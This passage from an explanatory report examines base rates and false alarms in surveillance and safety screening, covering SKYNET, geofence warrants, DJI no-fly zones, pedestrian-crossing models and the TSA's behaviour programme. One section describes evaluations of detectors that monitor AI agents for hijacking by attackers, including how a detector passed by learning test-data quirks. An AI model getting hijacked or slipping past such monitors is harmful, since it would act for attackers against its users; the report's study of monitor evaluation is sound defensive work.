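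Their one real case is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, made in the days after the attacks. Asher searched for people with characteristics that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion, and ended with 1,200 names. Five were hijackers. Jonas and Harper describe this as a false positive rate of more than 99%, by which they mean the share of listed people who were not hijackers. (The share of innocent people who ended up on the list was about 4 in a million.)

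The result is more mixed than they suggest. Five hijackers in a list of 1,200 people is roughly 66,000 times their share of the population, and 1,200 people are few enough to investigate. But the list missed 14 of the 19 hijackers, and Asher chose his criteria after the attackers' identities and methods were known, so it is poor evidence that anyone could have made the same list a month earlier.

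### Adding more signals

Requiring many coincidences before the gate acts can reduce false alarms much less than it seems to, as Pollanen (2025) shows in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. In his example, a system checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made, and flags anyone with at least 15 suspicious matches. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on each attribute.

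The system accepts matches on any 15 of the 1,000 attributes, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose them. This makes a false alarm far more likely than if the designer had named 15 particular attributes in advance, when the chance that an innocent person matched them all would be 0.005^15, or about 3 × 10^−35. An innocent person has 5 matches on average, and the number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events. The chance of 15 or more matches is then about 0.0226%, which means 226 false alarms in a city of a million innocent people (the exact calculation gives about 216). If the city also had ten real targets and the system caught them all, the PPV would be about 4%.

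In the example, an analyst who sees a flagged person's 15 suspicious matches may make the common error of calculating the probability of those particular 15. The relevant number is the probability that an innocent person would have any 15 matches.

Pollanen also concludes that beyond a certain scale, neither a different threshold nor a better algorithm can prevent failure. His model doesn't fully support this, because raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 cuts expected false alarms from 226 to about 0.3. Whether the system is still useful then depends on how many matches a real target has, and his main results don't cover this because they assume everyone is innocent. If targets also follow a Poisson distribution and average 25 matches, a threshold of 20 catches 87% of them and the system works very well. If they average 10, a threshold of 20 catches 0.3% and even a threshold of 15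 catches only 8%. More data helps when it separates targets from other people, which has to be measured.

His argument about growth has a similar weakness. In one example, a border system starts with 100 attributes, a threshold of 5 matches and a 1% chance that an innocent traveller matches any given attribute. If the number of attributes grows by 50% a year, the average innocent traveller reaches the threshold after about four years. This is a fair warning to agencies that keep adding data without revisiting their rules, but agencies can revisit them. The system would also have a problem on the first day, when about 0.4% of innocent travellers would already have 5 or more matches.

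The model makes two other assumptions that matter:

- It treats matches as independent of each other. Real attributes tend to cluster, which usually makes things worse. When Pollanen counted 15 ordinary traits, such as self-employment and long working hours, in census records of 30,162 people, thresholds of 4 to 7 traits flagged 1.1 to 1.6 times as many people as the formula predicted.
- It gives every match the same weight. A system that used likelihood ratios would count a rare match for more than a common one, and would probably do better than a simple tally.

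He had no data from a working surveillance system, so the 226 false alarms illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate anything real.

Pollanen contrasts his system with DNA databases, which can find one person among millions. The chance that an innocent person's full DNA profile matches is about 1 in a trillion or less. In a database of a million people, the chance of any false match is therefore about one in a million, so a match is very strong evidence. The search works because its false positive rate is far below the base rate of the person sought. Behaviour would have to be about as distinctive as DNA to support the same kind of search.

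### People whom the system watches more

The number of false alarms also depends on how much data a system holds about a person. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. The system checks 100 attributes and flags anyone with 3 or more matches. Each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching in the first neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the second, which has more surveillance.

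| | Lightly watched | Heavily watched |
|---|---|---|
| Chance match per attribute | 0.5% | 2% |
| Average matches per person | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of people flagged | 1.4% | 32.3% |
| False alarms | about 1,400 | about 32,300 |

The same rule applies in both neighbourhoods, and nobody in either has done anything wrong, but four times the exposure produces 23 times as many false alarms. This is because three matches are rare for someone who averages half a match but common for someone who averages two.

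The census records show the same pattern. Asian and Pacific Islander men had 2.5 times as many of the 15 traits on average as Black women did. At a threshold of 3 traits the rule flagged them 4 times as often, and at a threshold of 6 about 30 times as often. (The paper also gives a ratio of 107 at a threshold of 7, but the group sizes imply that this figure rests on a single flagged woman.)

A higher threshold for the second neighbourhood would remove much of the disparity. If the system required 6 matches there, it would flag about 1.7% of people, close to the 1.4% in the first. Pollanen grants that separate thresholds might equalise the rates, but he objects that they would write the unequal surveillance into the rules, and he argues that only equal data collection can remove the disparity. But there is also a statistical reason to adjust. A match that 2% of innocent people have by chance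 is weaker evidence than one that 0.5% have, so a rule that counts both as one point overstates the evidence against the people under the most surveillance.

### A good ranking can still mean bad alarms

Developers often report a detector's quality as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is the same whether half of all cases are harmful or one in a million.

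A test set with many attacks can hide how often a detector's alarms would be false when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested programs that read AI agents' records for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions at the threshold they used. About half the test sessions were attacks, so about 80% of its alarms would be true. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be true, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alarms would be true.

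The share of alarms that are true (the positive predictive value, or PPV) also depends on the kind of harmless case. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alarms were true when all the harmless sessions were routine, but only 3.9% were true when all of them were designed to be hard to tell from attacks. A published PPV therefore means little unless the developer also says which harmless cases were used to calculate it.

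Abbasi and colleagues also reviewed eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed attacks with harmless sessions, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share. Users can correct for the difference between the test share and the true base rate if they know the base rate, but in screening for rare threats they usually don't.

One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.999 and no false alarms in the test, but it had learned quirks in how the test data were written. When they tried it on a different collection of records, its AUROC was 0.52, about what guessing would achieve. A near-perfect result on a rare threat is a reason to check what the detector has learned.

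### Starting from a higher base rate

Kim Taipale, who directed a policy research centre, answered Jonas and Harper before the US Senate a month after their paper appeared. In Taipale (2007), *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, he accepts their arithmetic. In his example, a 99.9% accurate program screens 300 million people, of whom 3,000 are terrorists, and produces 2,997 true alarms and 299,997 false ones, a PPV of about 1%. He objects that real systems don't run one program once over everybody and then act against everyone it flags.

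Designers can start with a group in which the threat is more common. Suppose that in the example of a million uses, 5 of the 10 malicious ones fall within an identifiable group of 1,000. If the gate screens only that group, the base rate is 0.5% and the PPV is about 33%, with 10 false alarms instead of 10,000. But the gate never examines the other 5 malicious uses, and picking the group soundly takes evidence the gate doesn't have.

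The two sides are closer on this point than they sound. Jonas and Harper want investigators to follow links from known suspects, which is another way of starting from a high base rate. In late August 2001 the FBI was already looking for two of the future hijackers, and the group shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card. Taipale gives the example of two people sharing a frequent-flyer number, which may mean nothing in itself but is worth investigating if one of them is a suspected terrorist.

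People with access to secrets could do more damage as spies, but they aren't necessarily more likely to be spies, so testing only them doesn't necessarily raise the base rate. In 2002 a commission on FBI security proposed polygraph tests only for staff who might pose the greatest risk to national security, and claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council replied that fewer tests would mean fewer false alarms in total, but that any single failed test would be just as likely to be wrong.

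### Screening in stages

A system can also send everyone it flags to a second check. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, the PPV rises quickly. In the main example, the first check flags about 10 malicious users and 10,000 harmless ones. The second leaves 9.8 malicious users and 100 harmless ones, for a PPV of about 9%. A third leaves 9.7 and 1, which raises the PPV to about 91%, and the system still catches 97% of the malicious users.

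It is hard to make the two checks' errors independent, as in the example of the night repair workers in the alley. If the second check wrongly flags 30% of the harmless people who failed the first, instead of 1%, about 3,000 remain flagged and the PPV is 0.3%. The second check therefore needs a different kind of evidence from the first.

Doctors can use an imperfect screening test because they can follow a positive result with a more accurate test, which is often more invasive or expensive. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test. The council saw good theoretical reasons to think that screening in stages would help catch spies, but found no serious studies of it.

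Each stage also misses some real targets. With a sensitivity of 70% per stage, three stages catch only 34% of them. Taipale proposes to find the rest by tracing the contacts of the people the system catches, and cites work on model systems in which this left almost no false negatives. Contact tracing can only find people who belong to a network, so it would miss a man who plans a shooting alone. Taipale said that research on real systems was still needed to determine whether the remaining drawbacks could be acceptable.

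### When a mild response makes false alarms bearable

A low PPV matters less if little happens to the people the gate flags. Jonas and Harper note that well over 90% of the people who receive targeted advertising by post don't buy anything. Few people mind, because each mistake costs the company perhaps a dollar and takes up a moment of the recipient's time. The less harm a false alarm does compared with a missed threat, the lower the probability at which it makes sense to act.

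With a PPV of 0.1%, only one alarm in 1,000 is correct, so an alarm might justify asking the user one extra question, but hardly locking a weapon or calling the police. The National Research Council similarly held that if agencies use the polygraph for screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never decide anyone's career by itself. Taipale wanted the same limit on data mining.

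Investigations still take time. If someone spends half an hour on each of the 10,000 false alarms in the main example, that is 5,000 hours of work to find 10 people. A response that is meant to be mild can also become severe when nobody can settle the cases. According to the commission on FBI security, the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, sometimes for years.

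## What location reveals about purpose

Location is one of the easiest signals to collect. More than 500 million people have turned on Google's Location History, which records a phone's position about every two minutes, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). But a location record describes a device, so anyone using it to judge a person's purpose has to infer that the phone really was there, that its owner was carrying it, that the owner stopped instead of passing by, and that they came for a harmful reason rather than an ordinary one.

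### From a position to a reason

Location History combines GPS with signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and cell towers, and it can place a phone within about 20 metres. That is often too coarse to tell a person inside a house from a person on the pavement outside. Some records are much less precise. In the *Chatrie* case, police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around a robbed credit union. According to a case summary, Midpage's *United States v. Chatrie*, one phone's position had a margin of error of about 387 metres, so the phone might have been anywhere in an area almost seven times as large as the circle.

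How long a phone stays in a place helps to separate visitors from passing traffic. A cyclist at 18 km/h covers 600 metres in two minutes and could cross the police's circle without leaving a record, so several records in a row suggest that someone stayed. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported that Google gave the police 209 location points from 19 accounts. That is an average of 11 points, or roughly 22 minutes, per account. But the length of a stay doesn't distinguish a robber preparing to act from a customer in a queue.

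Two phones being in the same place at the same time (co-presence) can suggest that their owners know each other. Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* notes that location records can reveal which friends, "or at least their phones", are moving alongside a person. Passengers on a bus also move together, so the evidence is stronger if the same two phones are repeatedly together in different places. Even then, it is evidence of a relationship, which is relevant to a crime only if something else already implicates one of the two people.

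Repeated routes are harder to interpret. Volunteers in Baker and colleagues' study took a repeated detour as a sign of a goal, but most repeated routes have ordinary explanations, such as commuting or walking a dog.

Being at a place is weak evidence of a harmful purpose when most people there have ordinary reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a town of 100,000 is planning to rob a bank and has a 90% chance of visiting it in the week beforehand, when 2% of the other residents also visit. A visit has a likelihood ratio of 45, but there are about 2,000 visitors and at most one of them is the robber. Places that attract criminals, such as banks, shops and stations, tend to attract many other people too.

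The US government made a similar point in *Chatrie*, arguing that two hours of location data reveal little about a person. Its lawyers wrote that a single stop at a doctor's office does not identify the reason for the visit. The majority of the justices replied that some trips are inherently private, such as those to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. The government's point fits an ordinary doctor's office, but most patients at a specialised clinic have the same reason to be there, so their presence is informative. Few places are used mainly for harm, so location tends to expose people's private lives more readily than their crimes.

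### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to identify couriers for terrorist groups in Pakistan from how their phones moved and whom they called. The Intercept revealed the programme, SKYNET, in 2015 by publishing leaked slides. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the agency had records on 55 million phone users and calculated 80 variables for each.

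The NSA's leaked *SKYNET* slides describe a test based on seven known couriers. Analysts trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish six of the couriers from other Pakistanis. They then checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated the test with each courier held out in turn. For comparison, they used 100,000 random phone identifiers, which they assumed did not belong to targets. When they set the threshold so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random sample. The analysts described this result as "very low false alarm rates, if we're allowed to miss half of them".

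The sensitivity is 50%, the false positive rate is 0.18% and the likelihood ratio is about 278. That is a strong signal, but the population is 55 million users. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) also reports a lower false positive rate, 0.008%, which the NSA reached in some of its tests. The table applies both rates to all 55 million users. The true number of couriers is unknown, so the last column assumes, for illustration, that 1,000 of the users were couriers and that the program found half of them.

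| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% |

At the higher rate, Pakistan would have needed about 198,000 couriers for half the alarms to be correct.

The published rates may also be too favourable. Patrick Ball, a data scientist who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic". According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, his criticism is that a flaw in how the agency trained the program makes the results unsound. The slides do describe holding each courier out of training, so the program wasn't simply recognising phones it had already seen. But the seven known couriers are unlikely to be a random sample of all couriers. The agency may have known about them because they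 worked together or used the same roads. If so, a program trained on six of them would find the seventh far more easily than it would find a courier with no connection to the group.

Seven cases are also too few to measure sensitivity. If the program found four of the seven, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The false positive rate comes from a far larger random sample of Pakistanis, but such a sample contains few people who live like couriers. Another slide shows that the comparison group matters. In initial experiments, the NSA could set the threshold so that the miss rate and false alarm rate were equal, at 10–20%, but performance was "much worse" against phones that had been in Pakistan and had not appeared outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

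The system apparently flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who has denied being a member of al-Qaeda. Nextgov points out that he often travelled to conflict areas to report. A reporter who meets militants may take the same roads and call some of the same numbers as a courier who serves them, so 80 variables about travel and calls may do little to distinguish the two.

The public doesn't know what the NSA did with the scores. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Porup, 2016) connects them with drone strikes and quotes a former director of the CIA and the NSA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". That remark doesn't establish that a high SKYNET score ever led to a strike. A high score might only have led an analyst to take a second look, which would make the false alarms much less serious. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an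 American whose lawyer said that the US had been trying to kill him, went to court, but a judge dismissed the case after the government claimed that it would expose state secrets. When SPYSCAPE asked the NSA for *SKYNET* whether it still used the program or a variation of it, the NSA did not answer.

### Geofence warrants

SKYNET screened a population for people who might be dangerous. A geofence warrant starts from a crime that has already happened. Police who have no suspect draw a boundary around the scene and require a company to hand over data on the phones inside it. The question is who was there, and police infer guilt afterwards from other evidence. Google and law enforcement officials worked out a procedure with three steps:

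1. Google provides location data, without names, for every phone inside the boundary during a set period.
2. Police choose some of those phones, and Google provides their movements over a longer period, including outside the boundary.
3. Police shorten the list again, and Google provides names, email addresses and phone numbers.

Google received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

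In *Chatrie*, a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, on 20 May 2019 and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage established that he had come from the corner of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a phone. The police asked for data from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it, and got 19 users. They cut the list to nine and then to three, including Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards. He later pleaded guilty, keeping his right to appeal, and received a 141-month sentence.

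This search began with a far higher base rate than SKYNET's because, if the robber's phone was in the data, he was one of 19 users. The police also knew when he had arrived and left, so they could check each phone's movements against those times. A gate meant to prevent a crime has no such times to check against, because the crime hasn't happened yet.

The average chance that any one of the 19 was the robber is about 5% only if the robber was in Google's data, which covered only people who had switched on Location History. The government estimated that about a third of account holders had done so, a figure the majority thought too low. If the robber had a one-in-three chance of having it on, the average falls below 2%. When the offender is missing from the data, the procedure can still produce the names of three innocent people.

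This may have happened often. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) says the technique may be "mostly a dud". It quotes Richard Salgado, who helped create Google's policy on these warrants and described them as little more than "investigative lottery tickets". Salgado wrote that police abandoned many of them before the third step and that successes were rare. This is one person's recollection, and nobody seems to have published a success rate.

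Zachary McCoy's experience shows how an innocent person can get onto the list. In March 2019 he rode his bike in loops around his neighbourhood in Gainesville, Florida, while a fitness app on his phone recorded the route. Engadget's *Google location data led police to investigate an innocent cyclist* (2020) recounts that he passed a burgled house three times in an hour. The following January, Google emailed him to say it would release his data to the police unless he went to court within seven days. He hired a lawyer, and the police eventually dropped him as a suspect, according to Eloti Designs' *Google location data turned a random biker into a burglary suspect*.

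His lawyer said nothing tied him to the burglary "other than Google saying he was there on the street", according to The Markup's *What Are Geofence Warrants?* (2020). The three passes looked suspicious because a burglar might ride past a house several times before breaking in. But someone riding laps passes the same house on every lap, so the repetition added almost no evidence against him for anyone who knew about the laps.

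The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that police carry out a search under the amendment when they obtain even two hours of someone's Location History. The court did not decide whether the search in this case was unreasonable. It sent the case back to the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which must consider whether the warrant had probable cause at each step and described the search precisely enough. The appeals court may also reconsider whether the evidence is admissible anyway because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported in October that the appeals court had scheduled argument.

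Kerr argues that a warrant with narrow limits on time and area is lawful, and that the first step in *Chatrie* met this standard. In his view, a computer that scans millions of accounts for matches reveals nothing about the people who don't match. He is less sure about the second step. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that the second and third steps were unlawful because officers chose whom to examine more closely without returning to a judge. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. For three of the nine users they then chose, the data included trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

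The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had gone further in 2024. According to Kerr, it objected that these warrants never name a specific user to be identified. Kerr replies that the Supreme Court has long allowed police to search for evidence of who committed a known crime. But he has his own doubts about the technique, and he acknowledges that a low success rate would have given Chatrie a significant basis for arguing that the warrant lacked probable cause, which requires a fair probability of finding evidence.

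The ruling came after police had lost their main source of location data. Since July 2025 Google has stored Location History on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. Police can still ask other companies. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have all received such warrants, but Google was the only company known to respond.

### Drones that stopped at a boundary

A gate can also use location without inferring anything about purpose. In 2013 the Chinese drone maker DJI introduced GEO, a system that compared a drone's GPS position with a map of restricted zones, such as airports and prisons. If the drone was about to enter one, the system warned the pilot and stopped the drone from going in. DJI said it wanted to keep people from entering restricted airspace unintentionally.

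Location works well for restricting drones because the danger depends mostly on where the drone is. A drone above a runway can hit an aircraft whatever its pilot intends. Bringsjord's early design for a self-locking rifle also relied on location alone, but a rifle in a car passing through a restricted area is normally harmless, so the lock would mostly affect people who posed no danger.

GEO made different errors because its map contained no information about who had permission to fly. It blocked both a surveyor working for an airport and a hobbyist who had wandered too close. DJI acknowledged the problem in 2015, saying it wanted to accommodate a "vast variety of authorized applications" (Fortune, 2015), and it let users with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves. This added an identity check but still required no judgement of intent.

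On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped blocking flights in the United States. Its app now shows the official zones of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and warns pilots who approach them, but does not stop the drone. DJI (2025) argued that the block dated from a time when there were few rules for drones. Since then, regulators have published their own maps, and drones broadcast an identifying signal, Remote ID, that makes it easier to catch offenders. The company also said that the operator is ultimately responsible and must get any authorisation directly from the FAA. It had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

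Critics doubted that a warning was enough. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* pointed out that the old system had kept pilots away from nuclear power plants, airports and wildfires. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) noted that pilots can bypass the new warning, and that an unauthorised DJI drone had just collided with a firefighting plane. One collision doesn't show how many the block used to prevent, and DJI's statement gives no figures for those or for the authorised flights the block had stopped. A warning probably works nearly as well as a block for a pilot who has strayed by mistake and reads it. It does much less to stop a pilot who knows about the restriction and wants to film the fire anyway, and authorities can catch that pilot through Remote ID only after the drone is in the aircraft's path.

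## What posture and movement reveal about purpose

Unlike a location record, a camera shows how a person stands, moves and holds an object. How much this reveals depends on which purpose the system is trying to detect. The most favourable case is predicting whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step into the road, which self-driving cars must do.

### Will the pedestrian cross?

Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, describe one of the most accurate recent models. It observes a pedestrian for 16 video frames, or 0.53 seconds, and predicts whether that person will start to cross between one and two seconds later. Its inputs are the images from the car's camera, a box marking the pedestrian in each frame, and the car's speed. The model works in four steps:

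1. It predicts the pedestrian's path and the car's speed over the next two seconds.
2. It draws the observed and predicted boxes onto the images and analyses them, so that it considers the pedestrian's appearance together with the likely path.
3. It measures distances and angles from the pedestrian to the road, the pavement, nearby vehicles and other pedestrians.
4. It combines the results into one answer, crossing or not crossing.

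Landry and Akhloufi's model gets posture only from the images, while many competing models also estimate the positions of the pedestrian's joints, a more direct measure of posture.

Researchers usually test these models on two collections of video filmed from cars. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 clips from North America and Europe in varied weather. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has almost ten times as many frames, but it covers only Toronto in clear weather. *TrajFusionNet* (2025), which describes the model's predecessor, notes that PIE's pedestrians vary more in appearance and behaviour.

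The new model is right 93% of the time on PIE and 89% on JAAD. On PIE, it identifies 88% of crossings (its sensitivity), and 86% of its crossing predictions are correct (its positive predictive value). On JAAD, its sensitivity is 82% and its positive predictive value is 65%.

Accuracy makes the models look better than they are, because most pedestrians in the tests don't cross. The published error rates imply that crossings make up about a quarter of the test cases in PIE and a fifth in JAAD. A program that always answered "not crossing" would therefore be right about 75% of the time on PIE and 80% on JAAD.

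Models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross are much less accurate on JAAD when the easy cases are removed. According to *ACIT* (2025), the full dataset has 495 pedestrians who cross, 191 who don't, and another 2,100 who are away from the road and not crossing. Without those 2,100, 72% of the pedestrians cross, so always answering "crossing" would be right about 72% of the time if the test videos have the same mix. On this subset, the model in *ACIT* is 70% accurate, and the models in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) and *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) are both about 74% accurate. The same three models score between 89% and 93% on the full dataset.

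So the models are good at recognising that someone far from the road won't cross, which depends largely on location, but much worse at telling apart two people at the kerb. On the harder subset, the AUROC is only 0.62 for the 2025 model in *ACIT* and 0.70 for the 2026 one, where guessing would score 0.5. For a safety gate, distinguishing a gunman from a shopper in the same car park is more like this subset than the full dataset.

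The scores also depend on the streets in the training data. Landry and Akhloufi trained several models on both datasets together and tested them on each one. They had to leave out the car's speed because JAAD doesn't give it in numbers. Their own model was still right 89% of the time on JAAD, but it caught only 62% of the crossings, down from 82%. An older model, which scored 83% on JAAD when trained on that dataset alone, fell to 20% because it predicted that almost everyone would cross.

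Leaving out the car's speed explains part of the decline. On PIE, removing it cut the share of crossings the model caught from 88% to 76%. Speed isn't a fact about the pedestrian, but people were driving these cars, and they probably slowed down for anyone who looked ready to cross. The model may therefore be relying partly on the driver's judgement.

The standard test of "crossing intention" checks only whether the person crosses. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that the PIE dataset labels intention and action separately. Someone waiting for a gap in traffic intends to cross, but the standard test counts them as not crossing if they don't do so within two seconds.

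Crossings are easier to predict than attacks. They are common, and researchers can see within seconds whether someone crossed, so they can collect thousands of reliably labelled examples. PIE alone supplied 4,770 training sequences. Pedestrians rarely have a reason to hide what they are about to do, and they can't cross without moving towards the road. Predictions also only need to cover the next second or two. Even *MTF-Net* (2026), which tests longer horizons, stops at four seconds.

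The base rate matters most. On PIE, the published figures imply a false positive rate of about 5% and a likelihood ratio of about 17. That is useful when a quarter of pedestrians cross, but if only one in 10,000 did, an equally strong signal would leave the probability of crossing at about 0.2%.

### Scoring airline passengers

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to identify a much rarer group, people with "mal-intent", by looking for signs in passengers' behaviour at airport checkpoints. TSA began testing the programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), in 2003 and had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports by 2012. SPOT had cost about $900 million since 2007, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

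In SPOT, officers scored passengers by observing them. Two officers watched the queue, chatted briefly with passengers and compared them with what was normal at that checkpoint. TSA trained the officers to recognise 94 indicators, including signs of stress, fear and deception, and passengers received points for their behaviour and appearance. TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to assess an average passenger.

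A passenger who reached the first threshold had to undergo a pat-down and a search of their belongings, while officers asked casual questions and kept looking for signs. This took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if the passenger then reached a second threshold or if they found something such as a forged document.

GAO counted the results at 49 airports over two years:

| Stage | Passengers | Share of those referred |
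|---|---|---|
| Officers refer the passenger for extra screening | about 61,000 | 100% |
| Officers call the police | about 8,700 | 14% |
| Police make an arrest | 365 | 0.6% |

At 13 minutes each, the referrals took about 13,000 hours, or 36 hours for every arrest. An arrest is also a poor measure of what SPOT was meant to find. The recorded reasons for the arrests were forged documents, suspected drugs, undeclared currency, outstanding warrants, immigration status and "other". Someone with an outstanding warrant may well be nervous near a police officer without being a threat to the plane.

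TSA officials said that air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism. They rarely, if ever, learned what those agencies found, so the programme lacked ground truth for the cases closest to its purpose. It also had no figure for how many dangerous passengers its officers missed.

### Does nervousness indicate a threat?

To assess the science behind the indicators, GAO reviewed four meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. They covered more than 400 studies of lie detection over 60 years. People who judged from behaviour identified deception correctly 54% of the time, about as well as guessing. If they were equally accurate with liars and honest people, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. Fidgeting, shifting posture and avoiding eye contact were only weakly related to lying. One meta-analysis found that people move their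 hands, feet and legs less when they lie, although it is commonly believed that they move more.

Most of this research concerns lying about something that has already happened. GAO found little research on whether behaviour reveals what someone intends to do. A 2008 review for the Department of Defense found no scientific evidence that future behaviour or intent can be inferred from signs of fear or nervousness. A pedestrian has to approach the road to cross it, but an attacker doesn't have to look nervous, and a passenger may look nervous because they are afraid of flying.

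Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers had no part in any referral in two years. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation in referral rates than anything else GAO examined. TSA suggested that differences in passengers between airports might explain this, but it couldn't supply the data to test it.

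Its main evidence was a 2011 study published by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. The study compared passengers whom officers chose using SPOT with those chosen at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the measure. "High-risk" meant someone who carried forged documents or serious prohibited items, or whom the police arrested.

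GAO found several problems with the comparison:

- Passengers selected by SPOT began the extra screening with enough points to have reached the first threshold, while randomly selected passengers began with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so the SPOT group was more likely to meet a police officer and be arrested.
- The officers knew which passengers were random and may have searched them less carefully.
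- Some officers didn't select people randomly. At one airport they called out a number that came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger.
- TSA collected 61% of the random cases in three summer months, but only 33% of the SPOT cases.

The head start is the most serious problem for the arrest figures, because it would make SPOT look better even if the behaviours revealed nothing.

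The same DHS study reported that 14 of 41 indicators were more common among high-risk passengers. When GAO analysed the full set of referrals, it found 18 such indicators, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who were not high-risk, on at least one measure. An officer who gave points for those 20 would raise the score when it should fall. GAO warned, however, that the data were too unreliable for either analysis to show whether the indicators worked.

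There was also evidence that officers were profiling passengers. In a study of a similar programme in another country, passengers selected for their behaviour needed further questioning more often than passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical characteristics. At US airports, 5 of the 25 officers interviewed said they had seen colleagues profile passengers, and TSA fired a manager at Newark after an internal investigation. GAO couldn't check the overall pattern because the SPOT database didn't record race.

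### TSA's reply and the end of the programme

GAO recommended that TSA limit the programme's funding until it had valid evidence, but DHS disagreed. TSA argued in a draft of the reply that the study's known limitations did not bias the results enough to overturn them, and that an independent committee agreed that SPOT was substantially better than random screening. GAO responded that the committee had met for one day and had seen neither the data nor the full report.

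DHS also objected that the academic research did not reproduce conditions at an airport. The concern is reasonable, since a volunteer who lies in a laboratory risks much less than a terrorist does. GAO replied that its sources included high-stakes cases, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. But even if none of the academic research applied to airports, TSA would still have needed its own evidence that the method worked.

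DHS also replied that SPOT tried only to detect simple emotions such as fear and stress and then send people for more screening, not to identify liars or terrorists. That aim is more modest than the one in TSA's strategic plan, which said that the work must be dedicated to finding people "with the intent to do harm". It also doesn't explain the programme's cost, because finding frightened passengers improves security only if they are more likely to be dangerous.

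In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA until it reported the evidence for its behavioral indicators. TSA cut the list from 94 to 36, which still included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open, and gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of the sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only 3 provided valid evidence, and they supported 8 of the 36 indicators.

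TSA ended the separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 staff into ordinary screening, but it kept the method. HSToday reported that in August 2017 TSA began training ordinary screeners to use the 36 revised indicators, and that those screeners may still refer passengers who show signs of stress, fear or deception.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Posture matters even to a school gun detector, which looks for an object rather than inferring intent, because the way a person holds something affects what a camera appears to show. This contributed to an armed police response at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025.

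Baltimore County Public Schools uses software from Omnilert to search its camera footage for guns. If the software finds a likely gun, Omnilert's staff review the image and may forward it to the district, whose safety staff either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it. Principals and others receive the same messages, but only for information, according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

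That evening, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice and eating a bag of Doritos. The district gives this timeline:

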